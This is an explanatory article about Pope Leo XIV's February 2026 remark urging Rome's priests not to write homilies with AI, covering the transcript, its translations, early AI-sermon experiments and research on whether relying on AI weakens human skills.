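# Pope Leo XIV's advice to Rome's priests not to write homilies with AI

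## Homilies, the pope's role in Rome, and AI-written sermons before 2026

On 19 February 2026, Pope Leo XIV met the clergy of the Diocese of Rome in the Vatican's Paul VI Hall. During a question-and-answer session, he invited the priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence. His reasons were that an unused mind loses its ability and that AI can never share faith. The Holy See Press Office published the session in *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026).

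### What a homily is

A homily is the talk a priest or deacon gives after the Gospel reading at Mass to explain the readings and apply them to life. (A deacon is an ordained minister one rank below a priest.) "Sermon" is the general word for a religious talk in worship, and the usual one among Protestants and Jews.

The two main parts of the Mass are the Liturgy of the Word, when the congregation listens to the Bible, and the Liturgy of the Eucharist, when the priest consecrates bread and wine and the people receive communion. On an ordinary Sunday, the people hear a first reading, a psalm and a second reading, then stand for a passage from one of the four Gospels. They sit for the homily, ideally keep a short silence after it, and stand again to recite the Creed, a fixed statement of belief.

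The Church's general rules for Mass leave the preacher some freedom over his subject. According to the chapter that the US bishops' conference publishes as *The Structure of the Mass, Its Elements, and Its Parts*, he should explain some aspect of the readings, or of another text from that day's Mass, and take account of "the particular needs of the listeners". The readings come from a fixed schedule, so thousands of priests start from the same passages on the same Sunday, and much of the difference between their homilies comes from the people they are addressing.

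The priest who celebrates the Mass normally gives the homily. He may hand the task to another priest celebrating with him or, occasionally, to a deacon, but never to a lay person. Every Mass with a congregation on a Sunday or major feast must have a homily unless there is a grave reason to omit it. On other days the Church recommends one, especially in Advent, Lent and the Easter season. Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, wrote in *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013) that homilies should be brief and should not sound like lectures. He acknowledged that they often fail, writing that the laity suffer from having to listen to them and the clergy from having to preach them.

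The Church's strong emphasis on preaching at Mass is fairly recent. *Can chatbots write inspirational and wise sermons*, an article in The Conversation by a specialist in Catholic liturgy, traces its history. In the first Christian centuries, bishops did most of the preaching. Medieval priests could preach, but their main job was to say Mass. The celebrated preachers were often Franciscan and Dominican friars who preached in streets and city centres. Preaching at Sunday Mass gained importance over the following centuries, and the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) stressed it strongly. Since then the Church has treated preaching as a primary duty of every priest, including those with no great gift for it.

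### A week's preparation

Advisers to Catholic preachers largely agree on the order of work. The priest reads the texts early in the week and prays over them, studies them, leaves them alone for a while, then drafts, revises and practises aloud. *Fulfilled in Your Hearing* (1982), by a committee of the US bishops, describes a similar method, and American writers on preaching still quote it. It recommends finishing a draft at least two days before the homily, to leave time for changes. It also suggests that the priest spend an hour early in the week reading the texts with four or five parishioners, who tell him which words struck them and how those words relate to their own lives.

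Colin May, a lay writer on preaching, gives a day-by-day version in Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Short on Time*:

- On Monday the preacher reads the passages once and gathers study Bibles, commentaries and other resources.
- On Tuesday he reads them at least twice more, prayerfully, until a theme emerges.
- On Wednesday he makes an outline and hears the readings aloud.
- On Thursday he writes a draft.
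- On Friday he revises and practises.
- On Saturday he practises again and cuts what he can spare.

May wants one main idea per homily, which the preacher reaches by asking what Jesus is trying to tell people through that day's Gospel.

A contributor to The Priest (2025), a magazine for clergy, warns preachers not to turn to commentaries too soon. Commentaries can set a passage in its historical context, rule out some interpretations and suggest others, but the preacher should read the text himself first. The bishops' committee gave the same advice in 1982, forty years before ChatGPT. It was also wary of "homily services", publishers that supply material for preachers and sometimes finished homilies, because no outside writer can know how a particular congregation will hear a passage.

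Families of Parishes, which advises parishes, recommends in *Time for Homily Prep* that priests and deacons spend 10 to 15 hours a week on the Sunday homily. Weekday Masses, funerals and weddings need homilies too, and a contributor to The Priest (2024) remembers having to deliver three to five different ones within two or three days, too many to spend ten hours on each. The same writer warns against assuming that an hour on Friday afternoon is enough for Sunday's homily, which suggests that some priests think it is.

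Francis knew that priests might say they were too busy to prepare homilies. He asked them to set aside enough time every week, even if that left less for other important work, and called a preacher who does not prepare "dishonest and irresponsible". These standards don't show how much priests actually prepare. A priest too busy to meet them may be tempted by a program that can write a homily in seconds.

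### The pope as bishop of Rome

A Catholic diocese is a territory with its own bishop, who oversees its parishes and priests. The pope leads the worldwide Church and is also the bishop of Rome, so on 19 February Leo was meeting his own diocese's priests. Much of the talk was about local matters. Leo spoke of what it takes "to serve as Bishop of Rome", of his visit to Ostia the Sunday before, and of how the city had changed each time he came back to live there, though the potholes had not. Four priests asked questions on behalf of the rest. One of them, Francesco Melone, was a young priest whom Leo had ordained the previous May. Another, Giacomo Pavanello, whose question led to the remark about AI, runs a parish of about 40,000 inhabitants.

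A pope has little time to run a diocese, so a cardinal vicar runs the Diocese of Rome for him day to day. In 2026 this was Cardinal Baldo Reina, who introduced the four questioners. His powers come from a constitution that Francis issued in January 2023. According to *Pope Francis reorganises Vicariate of Rome to be more collegial* (Cernuzio, 2023), the cardinal vicar teaches, leads worship and governs the diocese on the pope's behalf. He must report to the pope before doing anything important or beyond ordinary administration. He runs the selection of new parish priests and submits the candidates to the pope, who makes the appointments. The vicar appoints assistant priests himself.

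Francis meant the reform to make the pope more present in Rome's affairs. Leo had direct power over the priests in the hall because he decides who gets a parish. That doesn't settle whether his advice creates a legal duty for them, and priests in other cities have other bishops.

### How a language model writes a sermon

ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a language model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes new text in reply to a request. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the program to make the right word a little more likely. After enough adjustments, the numbers capture grammar, many facts and the habits of different kinds of writing, including sermons,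 because preachers have put so many online. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it carries out instructions instead of merely continuing them.

When a priest asks an AI model for a five-minute homily on forgiveness, the model calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is, given the request, and picks one of the more likely ones. It adds that word to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the homily is finished. It can produce several hundred words in seconds. The model does not normally find a finished sermon and copy it, although it can reproduce well-known passages from its training data.

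This process has two familiar weaknesses. The first is that a short request leaves most details open, and the model fills them in with what is typical, so the homily could suit almost any parish. A priest can correct for this by describing his congregation, the week's events and the point he wants to make, and by pasting in his old homilies as models of style. The second is that the model can make things up, because it generates a fake but plausible quotation from Saint Augustine the same way it generates a real one. The liturgy specialist in The Conversation warned clergy in 2023 that chatbots made factual blunders and sometimes invented their sources. Newer models can search the web and work through a problem before they answer, which reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

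### Early trials, 2022 and 2023

Clergy began to experiment with AI-written sermons within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The East Hampton Star dates one of the first trials, by Rabbi Joshua Franklin of the Jewish Center of the Hamptons on Long Island, to December 2022. Franklin had writer's block before a Sabbath sermon. He told FOX 5 New York, in *Long Island rabbi uses artificial intelligence to create sermons*, that he had asked ChatGPT for about 1,000 words on vulnerability in the voice of a rabbi. It took him six or seven prompts. The sermon ran for four minutes, which at an ordinary speaking pace is closer to 600 words than 1,000.

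According to The Forward's *The rise of the robo-rabbi*, the sermon began with the week's Torah reading, in which Joseph forgives his brothers, and drew on the popular author Brené Brown to argue for being vulnerable with others. Franklin warned the congregation beforehand that he had plagiarised it, and afterwards he asked them to guess the author, but they could not. When he told them, some applauded, and he answered that he was "deathly afraid" because he had expected truck drivers to lose their jobs to AI long before rabbis did.

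That exchange comes from a report by David Crary of the Associated Press, which Fortune carried on 15 February 2023. Crary found that clergy were coming to agree that a chatbot could write a passable sermon but could not match the passion of real preaching. Todd Brewer, a New Testament scholar, had asked a chatbot for a Christmas sermon on Luke's account of the birth of Jesus, with quotations from three theologians and Barack Obama. He thought the result was better than several Christmas sermons he had heard but lacked human warmth. Rachael Keefe, a pastor in Minneapolis, posted a short essay in her online notes and revealed at the end that ChatGPT had written it. One member of her congregation called it "rather generic and a little bit eerie". Hershael York, who teaches preaching at a Baptist seminary in Kentucky, said that such sermons lacked a soul.

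Better software can address the complaints about the quality of the writing, but other complaints would remain however good the writing became. Mike Glenn, a Baptist pastor in Tennessee, said that a congregation listens for evidence that its pastor "has been with Jesus", which better writing can't provide. Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist specialist in technology ethics, worried more about the preachers. He said many were overworked and exhausted, and he could see why one might start passing off a machine's ideas as his own.

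Nearly everyone Crary quoted preaches or works with preachers, so they were judging a machine that might take over part of their own work. Franklin's listeners are better evidence of whether people can recognize an AI-written sermon, because they heard it before they knew where it came from. But they heard it from their own rabbi, who had chosen the theme.

On 9 June 2023, more than 300 people filled St. Paul's church in Fürth, Bavaria, for a 40-minute Lutheran service written largely by ChatGPT and spoken by a machine. The service was part of a large biennial convention of German Protestants. Jonas Simmerlein, a theologian and philosopher at the University of Vienna, had told ChatGPT that it was a preacher at the convention and asked it what a service would look like. He gave it the convention's motto, "Now is the time", and asked for psalms, prayers and a blessing. He told the Associated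 Press that, by his own rough estimate, about 98% of the service came from the machine.

Four computer-generated figures on a screen above the altar led the worship. The sermon was about leaving the past behind, overcoming the fear of death and keeping trust in Jesus. People laughed when one figure said, deadpan, that to keep their faith they must pray and go to church regularly. Some refused to say the Lord's Prayer aloud. Heiderose Schmidt, who works in IT, found "no heart and no soul" in the service, though she mostly described the delivery, by expressionless figures who talked too fast and in a monotone. Marc Jansen, a Lutheran pastor who had brought a group of teenagers, had expected worse and thought the language worked well, though it was a bit bumpy, but he found no emotion or spirituality in the service. Simmerlein later published survey data from people who attended in *Sacred Meets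 Synthetic*, and their opinions and experiences varied widely.

Simmerlein argued that pastors already look for ideas in literature and might as well ask a chatbot, and that writing sermons faster would leave them more time for individual parishioners. He did not want AI to replace pastors. A pastor lives with the congregation and buries its dead, he said, while the AI "does not know the congregation".

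The models that priests could use when Leo spoke in February 2026 wrote far better than the ChatGPT of 2023, and those of late 2026 are better still. They can sustain an argument over many pages and closely follow a preacher's own style. The platitudes that made people laugh in Fürth are therefore a poor guide to the homily a priest would get today.

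## What Leo told the priests on 19 February 2026

Popes often meet Rome's clergy at the start of Lent, the weeks of prayer and fasting before Easter. This was Leo's first Lenten meeting with them, and hundreds of priests came, according to Exaudi's *Pope Leo XIV exhorts the clergy of Rome* (2026). His predecessors had taken questions on the same occasion. Benedict XVI (2009), in *Incontro con i parroci e il clero della diocesi di Roma*, answered parish priests who spoke for themselves. Francis (2018), in *Incontro con i parroci di Roma*, answered questions that his vicar had collected and sorted by the priests' ages. The Vatican published Francis's answers as a plain transcription and said the diocese would prepare a more orderly text later. The published conversations keep the loose grammar of speech, which matters for a close reading of Leo's remark about AI.

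### The address and the four questions

Leo XIV began with an address about rekindling faith. He took the image from a letter in which the apostle Paul tells Timothy, a younger colleague, to rekindle the gift God gave him, as a person blows on embers under ash. Leo said that the fire in the diocese was still alight, but that tiredness, routine and the decline of religious practice had weakened it. Parishes still relied on families and society to pass on the faith, which left priests mainly to provide the sacraments (rites such as baptism and communion). Leo told the priests that they could no longer rely on this and that proclaiming the Gospel had to come first. He quoted Paul's question about how people are to hear of Christ "without a preacher". He also asked neighbouring parishes to plan together, and asked priests to spend time with young people, many of whom live without any reference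 to God. In the address, Leo mentioned the "virtual world" as part of young people's troubles but did not mention AI.

Cardinal Reina then explained that many priests had wanted to ask something, and that the organisers had grouped the questions by age. Four men spoke, in this order:

- Francesco Melone, for the young priests, asked how to bring the Gospel to young people as a credible adult, without turning it into entertainment.
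- Giacomo Pavanello asked what priests should put first in a large city where religion is losing its place.
- Romano De Angelis, a priest for 39 years and now a chaplain at a children's hospital, asked how priests can be friends in spite of gossip, factions and jealousy.
- Tonino Panfili, who remarked that even the pope was a year younger than he was, asked about priests who are old, sick and alone.

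None of them asked about AI. Leo brought it up himself, about halfway through his answer to Pavanello.

### The answer to Pavanello

Pavanello asked how priests could be effective in a postmodern culture without returning to methods that now look outdated. He described this as a question of inculturation, which means expressing the Christian message in the culture of a particular place and time. He said Christians have always done this but today's culture probably calls for a new form of it, and he asked how parishes could help this process rather than hinder it.

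Leo XIV admitted that he was still trying to work this out himself. He said a priest must first understand the community he serves. To illustrate this, he described how much Rome had changed between the three times he lived there, the first in the 1980s. A priest who moves to a new parish therefore can't assume that what worked in the old one will work again. "If you want to love someone, you must first get to know them," Leo said. He wanted parish priests and their councils to make a real effort to find out what their own parish was facing.

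His example was Ostia, the seaside district of Rome where he had made his first parish visit as bishop of Rome four days earlier. The texts of that visit are in the Vatican's official gazette, *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026). His homily there fairly illustrated what he was now recommending. In the Gospel for that day, Jesus warns that anger against a brother already deserves judgment. Leo connected this warning with violence among Ostia's teenagers, with drugs and with organised crime in the area. A homily written for any parish in the world would have left those things out. Leo did not use local knowledge as a decisive argument against AI, and it can't be one on its own, because a priest can give a chatbot the same facts.

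Leo then turned to a new subject, AI and the use of the internet, which he said "comes to us even if we do not want it" and is also part of a priest's life. He went on to make the remark that made the news: "Incidentally, I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence!"

"Incidentally" marks the remark as an aside in an answer about something else. "Invite" is a mild verb for a bishop to use with his own priests. "Temptation" is stronger, at least among clergy, because it means something attractive that a person ought to refuse. "Prepare" is the broadest word, since it could cover both asking a chatbot for a finished text and asking it what a Greek word in the Gospel means. Leo did not distinguish between the two, and nobody in the published dialogue asked him to.

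He gave his reasons at once. The brain needs use, he said, just as muscles die if people never move them. Intelligence "needs to be exercised a little so as not to lose this ability". In the middle of that sentence he switched from "our intelligence" to "your intelligence", applying the point directly to the priests in front of him. The claim is modest, since he asked only for "a little" exercise. It concerns the effect on the priest, so it would hold even if the AI's homily were excellent. Psychologists would have to establish whether minds do weaken in this way. Even if they do, a priest could meet this objection by letting AI write his homilies and using the time saved to study Hebrew.

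Leo addressed that next, saying, "But it takes much more than that." He began to describe what giving a true homily involves, explained in passing that it means sharing the faith, and then broke off to exclaim that AI will never be able to do that. The implied argument is that a true homily is an act of sharing faith, and AI cannot share faith, so AI cannot give a true homily. Because he said "never", better software would not change the conclusion. The argument depends on his definition of a homily, and on whether a believing priest who reads out an AI's words is still sharing his own faith.

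He called this "the most important part" and connected it to Pavanello's question. If priests want to offer something inculturated, something that belongs to the parish where they work, he said, "people want to see your faith", along with the priest's experience of having known and loved Christ and his Gospel. This was the closest Leo came to a direct answer on inculturation, and it suggests that the Gospel takes root in a place when a believer who lives there shows people what it has meant to him. Leo offered no evidence beyond his own experience for his factual claim about what congregations want.

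Leo said that a priest has to keep cultivating this faith, and that a life of prayer was part of the answer to "all questions", including those of the other priests. He wanted priests to spend time with God, listening to the Bible and praying the psalms, and not just get through the breviary "as quickly as possible". (The breviary, which he said he carries on his own phone, is the book of psalms, readings and prayers that priests recite at fixed times each day.) He also wanted them to tell God plainly about their difficulties, and gave the example "Why, Lord, what do you want from me? What can I do?"

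### Followers and likes

Leo XIV's remark about TikTok grew out of this advice on prayer. He said a priest whose life is rooted in God can "offer something that is not ours", then added, "It is not because I am that I offer what I am". That sentence is hard to parse in English, but he seems to have meant that a priest's own personality is not what makes his preaching worth hearing. Leo called the opposite belief a common deception on the internet and on TikTok, where people want to be themselves. He imitated someone who thinks they have so many followers and likes "because they see what I'm saying", and answered, "It is not you". If priests are not passing on the message of Christ, he said, "perhaps we are mistaken", and they need to reflect carefully and humbly on who they are and what they are doing.

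Leo's reasoning is that a priest's job is to hand on a message he has received. Followers and likes show that an audience enjoys watching him, but they can't show whether the message got through, and he may come to enjoy the numbers for their own sake. Leo's criticism applies only if the priest fails to pass on the message, so it doesn't cover one with a million followers who does. He did not tell priests to leave TikTok. Melone had raised a similar worry a few minutes earlier, when he said that prayer keeps priests from becoming the protagonists of their own ministry.

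Leo had just told the priests that people want to see *your* faith, so there is some tension in his then telling them that it is not about you. The two remarks fit together if a preacher is like a witness in court, who has to speak from his own experience but is there to talk about what happened, not about himself. On this view, an AI-written homily could state the Christian message accurately without coming from a believer, while a popular video could show a likeable priest and leave the message out. Leo objected to both within a few sentences, and both belong to the topic he had announced, AI and the internet.

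### The priest who had stopped reading

Leo spoke again about leaving the mind unused when he answered De Angelis, this time without mentioning technology. He had been describing a group of priests in Chicago who agreed on the day of their ordination to meet once a month. When Leo got to know them, one was 93 and the survivors were still meeting. They prayed together, then studied by discussing an article that one of them had chosen and sent round for everyone to read beforehand.

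Leo XIV told the priests that study has to continue throughout life. He recalled a priest who had once told him, "I haven't opened a book since I left the seminary". Leo thought this was sad for the man and for his parishioners, "who have to listen to God knows what".

That last phrase is about preaching. Leo's muscle comparison, which was about AI, covered only the harm an idle mind does to the priest. Here the congregation suffers as well, because a priest who has stopped learning gives them poor homilies. The story also shows that Leo's concern is older than chatbots and broader than AI, since AI played no part in this priest's decision to stop reading. The story could also be used against Leo's advice, because a lazy preacher's congregation might hear something better if he used AI. Leo's remedy was for the priest to start reading again, preferably with friends.

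Phones and screens came up in all four answers. Leo told Melone that young people live alone with their smartphones and mistake this for friendship. He told De Angelis that priests should meet in person and "not via a screen", although he granted that online meetings have some value. In his answer to Panfili, he praised lay people who take communion to the sick, but added that this does not entitle the priest to stay at home looking at the internet. Leo keeps his breviary on his phone, and his concern each time was with screens replacing time with other people rather than with devices as such. His advice on homilies is probably best read the same way, as a warning about what a priest stops doing when a machine does it for him.

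### What the Vatican published, and when

The conversation took place off camera and behind closed doors. On 19 February the Vatican announced only the speech, in the Holy See Press Office's *Incontro con il Clero della Diocesi di Roma* (2026). Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, reported on the speech the same day in *Pope Leo XIV meets with Priests of the Diocese of Rome* (Lubov, 2026). To learn about the questions, journalists had to ask people who had been in the hall.

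There are two accounts of this kind in English. *The Pope to Roman priests*, in the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, is based on unnamed people at the meeting. *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026), which the American site Catholic World Report carried on 20 February, is a translation of a story from the Italian Catholic agency ACI Stampa, whose reporter had spoken to one of the priests.

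Mancini's priest accurately recalled the order of the four questions and that the AI remark came in the answer to the second, just before the advice on prayer. He also recalled that the pope had "invited" the priests to use their brains, which supports the mild verb in the official text. But he gave one detail that the official text lacks, that priests were preparing homilies with AI "as he now sees and hears happening". The priest may have added this himself, or Leo may have said something like it that the Vatican's editors left out. If Leo did say it, he was reacting to a habit he had already noticed among clergy.

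The Vatican released the contents of the dialogue on Friday 20 February, according to Cernuzio's Vatican News report, *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests*. The English bulletin with the speech and the dialogue gives only the date of the meeting at the top, so a reader could easily think the transcript was published that day. The Holy See's *Speeches 2026 February* (2026) lists the text of the meeting in German, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Portuguese. The Italian text of the speech also appeared in the issue of the official gazette dated 6 March.

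### Differences in wording

Leo gave the speech in Italian and presumably answered Rome's priests in Italian too, so all the English versions of the AI remark are translations. The official one has the marks of a rushed job. A passage about the Chicago priests appears twice, for instance, the second time starting in the middle of a sentence. It is still by far the fullest record, but a single English word in it can't bear much weight. The versions differ most at these points:

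| Point | Leo XIV, transcript | Cernuzio | L'Unione Sarda |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | "I invite you to resist the temptation" | Leo "warned against" the temptation | "Resist and don't use artificial intelligence for homilies" |
| What happens without use | Muscles die; intelligence may lose "this ability" | Muscles die; intelligence may lose "this capacity" | "the brain dies if we don't move it" |
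| The step from the mind to faith | "But it takes much more than that" | "Moreover" | Leo "also emphasized" |
| TikTok | "a deception" | "an illusion" | A rebuke to "influencer priests" |

"Ability" and "capacity" mean the same thing here. "Deception" differs slightly from "illusion" because it usually involves a deceiver. In both translations, the person fooled is the one counting his own likes. "Illusion" fits the context slightly better, because Leo accused nobody of lying and went on to say that "perhaps we are mistaken".

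A more important difference is that the brain dies in L'Unione Sarda's version, whereas in the transcript and in Cernuzio's report the muscles die and the mind only risks losing an ability. The newspaper's readers would think the pope had made a much more drastic claim about the brain, which is easier to ridicule. The newspaper also narrowed the TikTok remark to priests who are influencers, although in the transcript Leo speaks of what "we" want and where "we" may be going wrong.

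Cernuzio's quotations are close to the transcript, and his changes are mostly cuts. He left out "Incidentally", so the remark no longer sounds like an aside, and he put it under a subheading that begins with the word "No". He also left out Leo's statement that sharing faith is the most important part, so with "Moreover" as the link, faith becomes just one more reason alongside exercising the brain. He cut the mention of Leo's phone from the sentence about the breviary, and he cut the part about the people who had to listen to the priest who gave up reading. These are ordinary cuts for a news report of a long conversation. But the National Catholic Reporter ran a story with the same English quotations, so at least some American readers read the remark in this shortened form, and the loss of "Incidentally" and "invite" made it easier for later reports to present the advice as a ban.

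A transcript can't record tone of voice, but L'Unione Sarda reported that Leo made the remark "jokingly but not entirely". That is believable, because he also joked during the rest of the session. He joked about Rome's potholes, suggested that the parish priest with the best cook should host the others for lunch, and warned after the last question that he might have no more answers that day. The official text has exclamation marks after both his invitation to resist AI and his claim that it can never share the faith. He was probably joking in the first, because he went straight from the second to what he called the most important part.

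## Does thinking weaken when AI does the work?

Leo's first reason for avoiding AI is that the mind, like a muscle, needs exercise. Researchers can test causal claims like this, and in the past few years they have run dozens of experiments on people who study or work with AI.

### What the muscle argument claims

Leo XIV gave the argument in a single sentence. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

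1. People who stop using a mental ability gradually lose it.
2. Preparing homilies uses a priest's intelligence.
3. A priest who has AI prepare his homilies stops using his intelligence in this way.
4. Therefore his intelligence will weaken.

The conclusion is broader than the premises allow. A runner who gives up running gets worse at running, but he can keep his arms strong by rowing. The premises show at most that the priest will get worse at preparing homilies and at whatever else depends on the same practice. Whether he gets worse at thinking in general depends on how much thinking he does in the rest of his week.

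It is also unclear what kind of loss the argument predicts. The comparison with muscles is more naturally read as a warning about deskilling than as a claim that the brain physically wastes away. Leo didn't make the physical claim, though one newspaper's version of his remark did. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had because a tool now does the work, so a priest who has preached well for twenty years would gradually forget how. A newly ordained priest who relies on AI from the start has little skill to lose, but he may never acquire it.

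All three involve cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Several randomised experiments support the worry about never acquiring a skill, but studies of deskilling have conflicting results, and none of the experiments below measured whether brain tissue shrinks.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the physical claim, because the researchers recorded people's brain activity. They had 54 people write essays over three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. The researchers measured the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and calculated how closely the signals at different points were related, which they call connectivity.

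Brain connectivity was strongest in the people without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Chow reported in TIME that they put in less effort with each essay and were often copying and pasting by the end. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing without tools, showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were still not fully engaged.

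Much of this is expected, because people who paste in an essay do less mental work and remember less of the text than people who write their own. That doesn't show that their ability to think is weakening. Only the fourth session offers evidence about lasting effects, and it had just 18 people, split between two groups.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, welcomed the research but thought its conclusions went too far. They calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. The original team had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they guarded against chance results. Their results and discussion sections also contradicted each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Lower connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy or a lack of motivation rather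 than less thinking. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the people with no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any outside help builds up a "cognitive debt".

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people think less while ChatGPT writes for them, but weak evidence that the effect lasts. It does not support the claim that the brain wastes away, because EEG records electrical signals, not brain size. To test that claim, a researcher would need to scan the same people's brains repeatedly over a long period.

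### People learning something new

Researchers have better evidence about skills people have not yet learned. In the most useful experiments, they randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it.

Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it covered about fifty mathematics classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of the answer.

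KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. When they all took a test without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% worse than those who had practised without it. The GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, so better practice results did not mean that pupils had learned more mathematics.

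Adults show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial run for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The trial recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

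The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives it as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

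Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
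| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Keen learners may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. The main comparison avoids the problem of self-selection because the researchers decided at random who got AI, but it covers at most 35 minutes of work and a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a career.

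Leo's word "temptation" seems apt, since the researchers also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

### Why hints and answers have different effects

The usual explanation is that people learn by doing the difficult part themselves. They try to recall something, get it wrong, find out why and try again. A program that supplies the answer lets them skip this, while one that gives a hint leaves them to work out the next step. The finished work may look equally good either way, because it reflects the program's help as well as the person's ability.

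*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, separates students who use AI to produce work, such as an essay, from those who use it to understand something. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education that the team collected, only 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect. Using AI to understand something had better results, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and stressed that almost all of the promising uses came with caveats.

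One experiment in the review is closer to homily writing than school algebra is. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The students with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Those who used AI mainly to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one alone. This result is milder than the Turkish pupils' lower scores, and it came from an exploratory comparison of students who had chosen how to use the AI. Still, the experiment suggests that a preacher could learn a lot about a Gospel passage from a chatbot, but that having it draft his homilies would not make him a better writer.

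But hints are not always better than answers. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from an AI model on practice tasks. Students who immediately got the right answer with an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether the program withholds the answer, since Bastani's tutor had used material from teachers. Two other experiments in the review found no significant benefit from making students try a task before they got AI help, or from offering help before they asked for it. It is plausible that students learn by doing the difficult part themselves, but researchers have not yet established which part they must do alone.

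Other work from 2026 is mostly consistent with the earlier experiments. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for AI did worse once it was gone, though this may be because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. Participants also asked more often when help cost them less, which matters for homilies because a chatbot will write one in seconds for almost nothing.

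Another team, led by Rismanchian, looked for longer-term effects in records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students began to spend less time on word problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which they could not. They also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. FutureEd, an education think tank, noted that the change had grown steadily over nearly three years. The researchers could not see whether students were using AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems that are easy to paste.

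A good meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, might settle some of this, but Sawchuk's *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026) reports on a review that found fatal flaws in the recent ones, which favoured AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate work and leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, but cautions that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

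Some warnings go much further. Fortune (2026) covered a report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that warned of "cognitive atrophy" in schoolchildren. The report drew on hundreds of interviews and more than 400 studies, but its purpose was to anticipate what could go wrong. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of students, describes a possible downward spiral in which students hand over mental work, become less able to do it and so hand over more. This adds a feedback loop to the muscle argument. The spiral could be real, but a survey can't show that it is happening, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence either way on long-term effects.

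### Skills that experts already have

Most priests who might use AI already know how to write a homily, so studies of experienced workers are more relevant to them. The best-known evidence that using AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

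Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. Allowing for chance, the real drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

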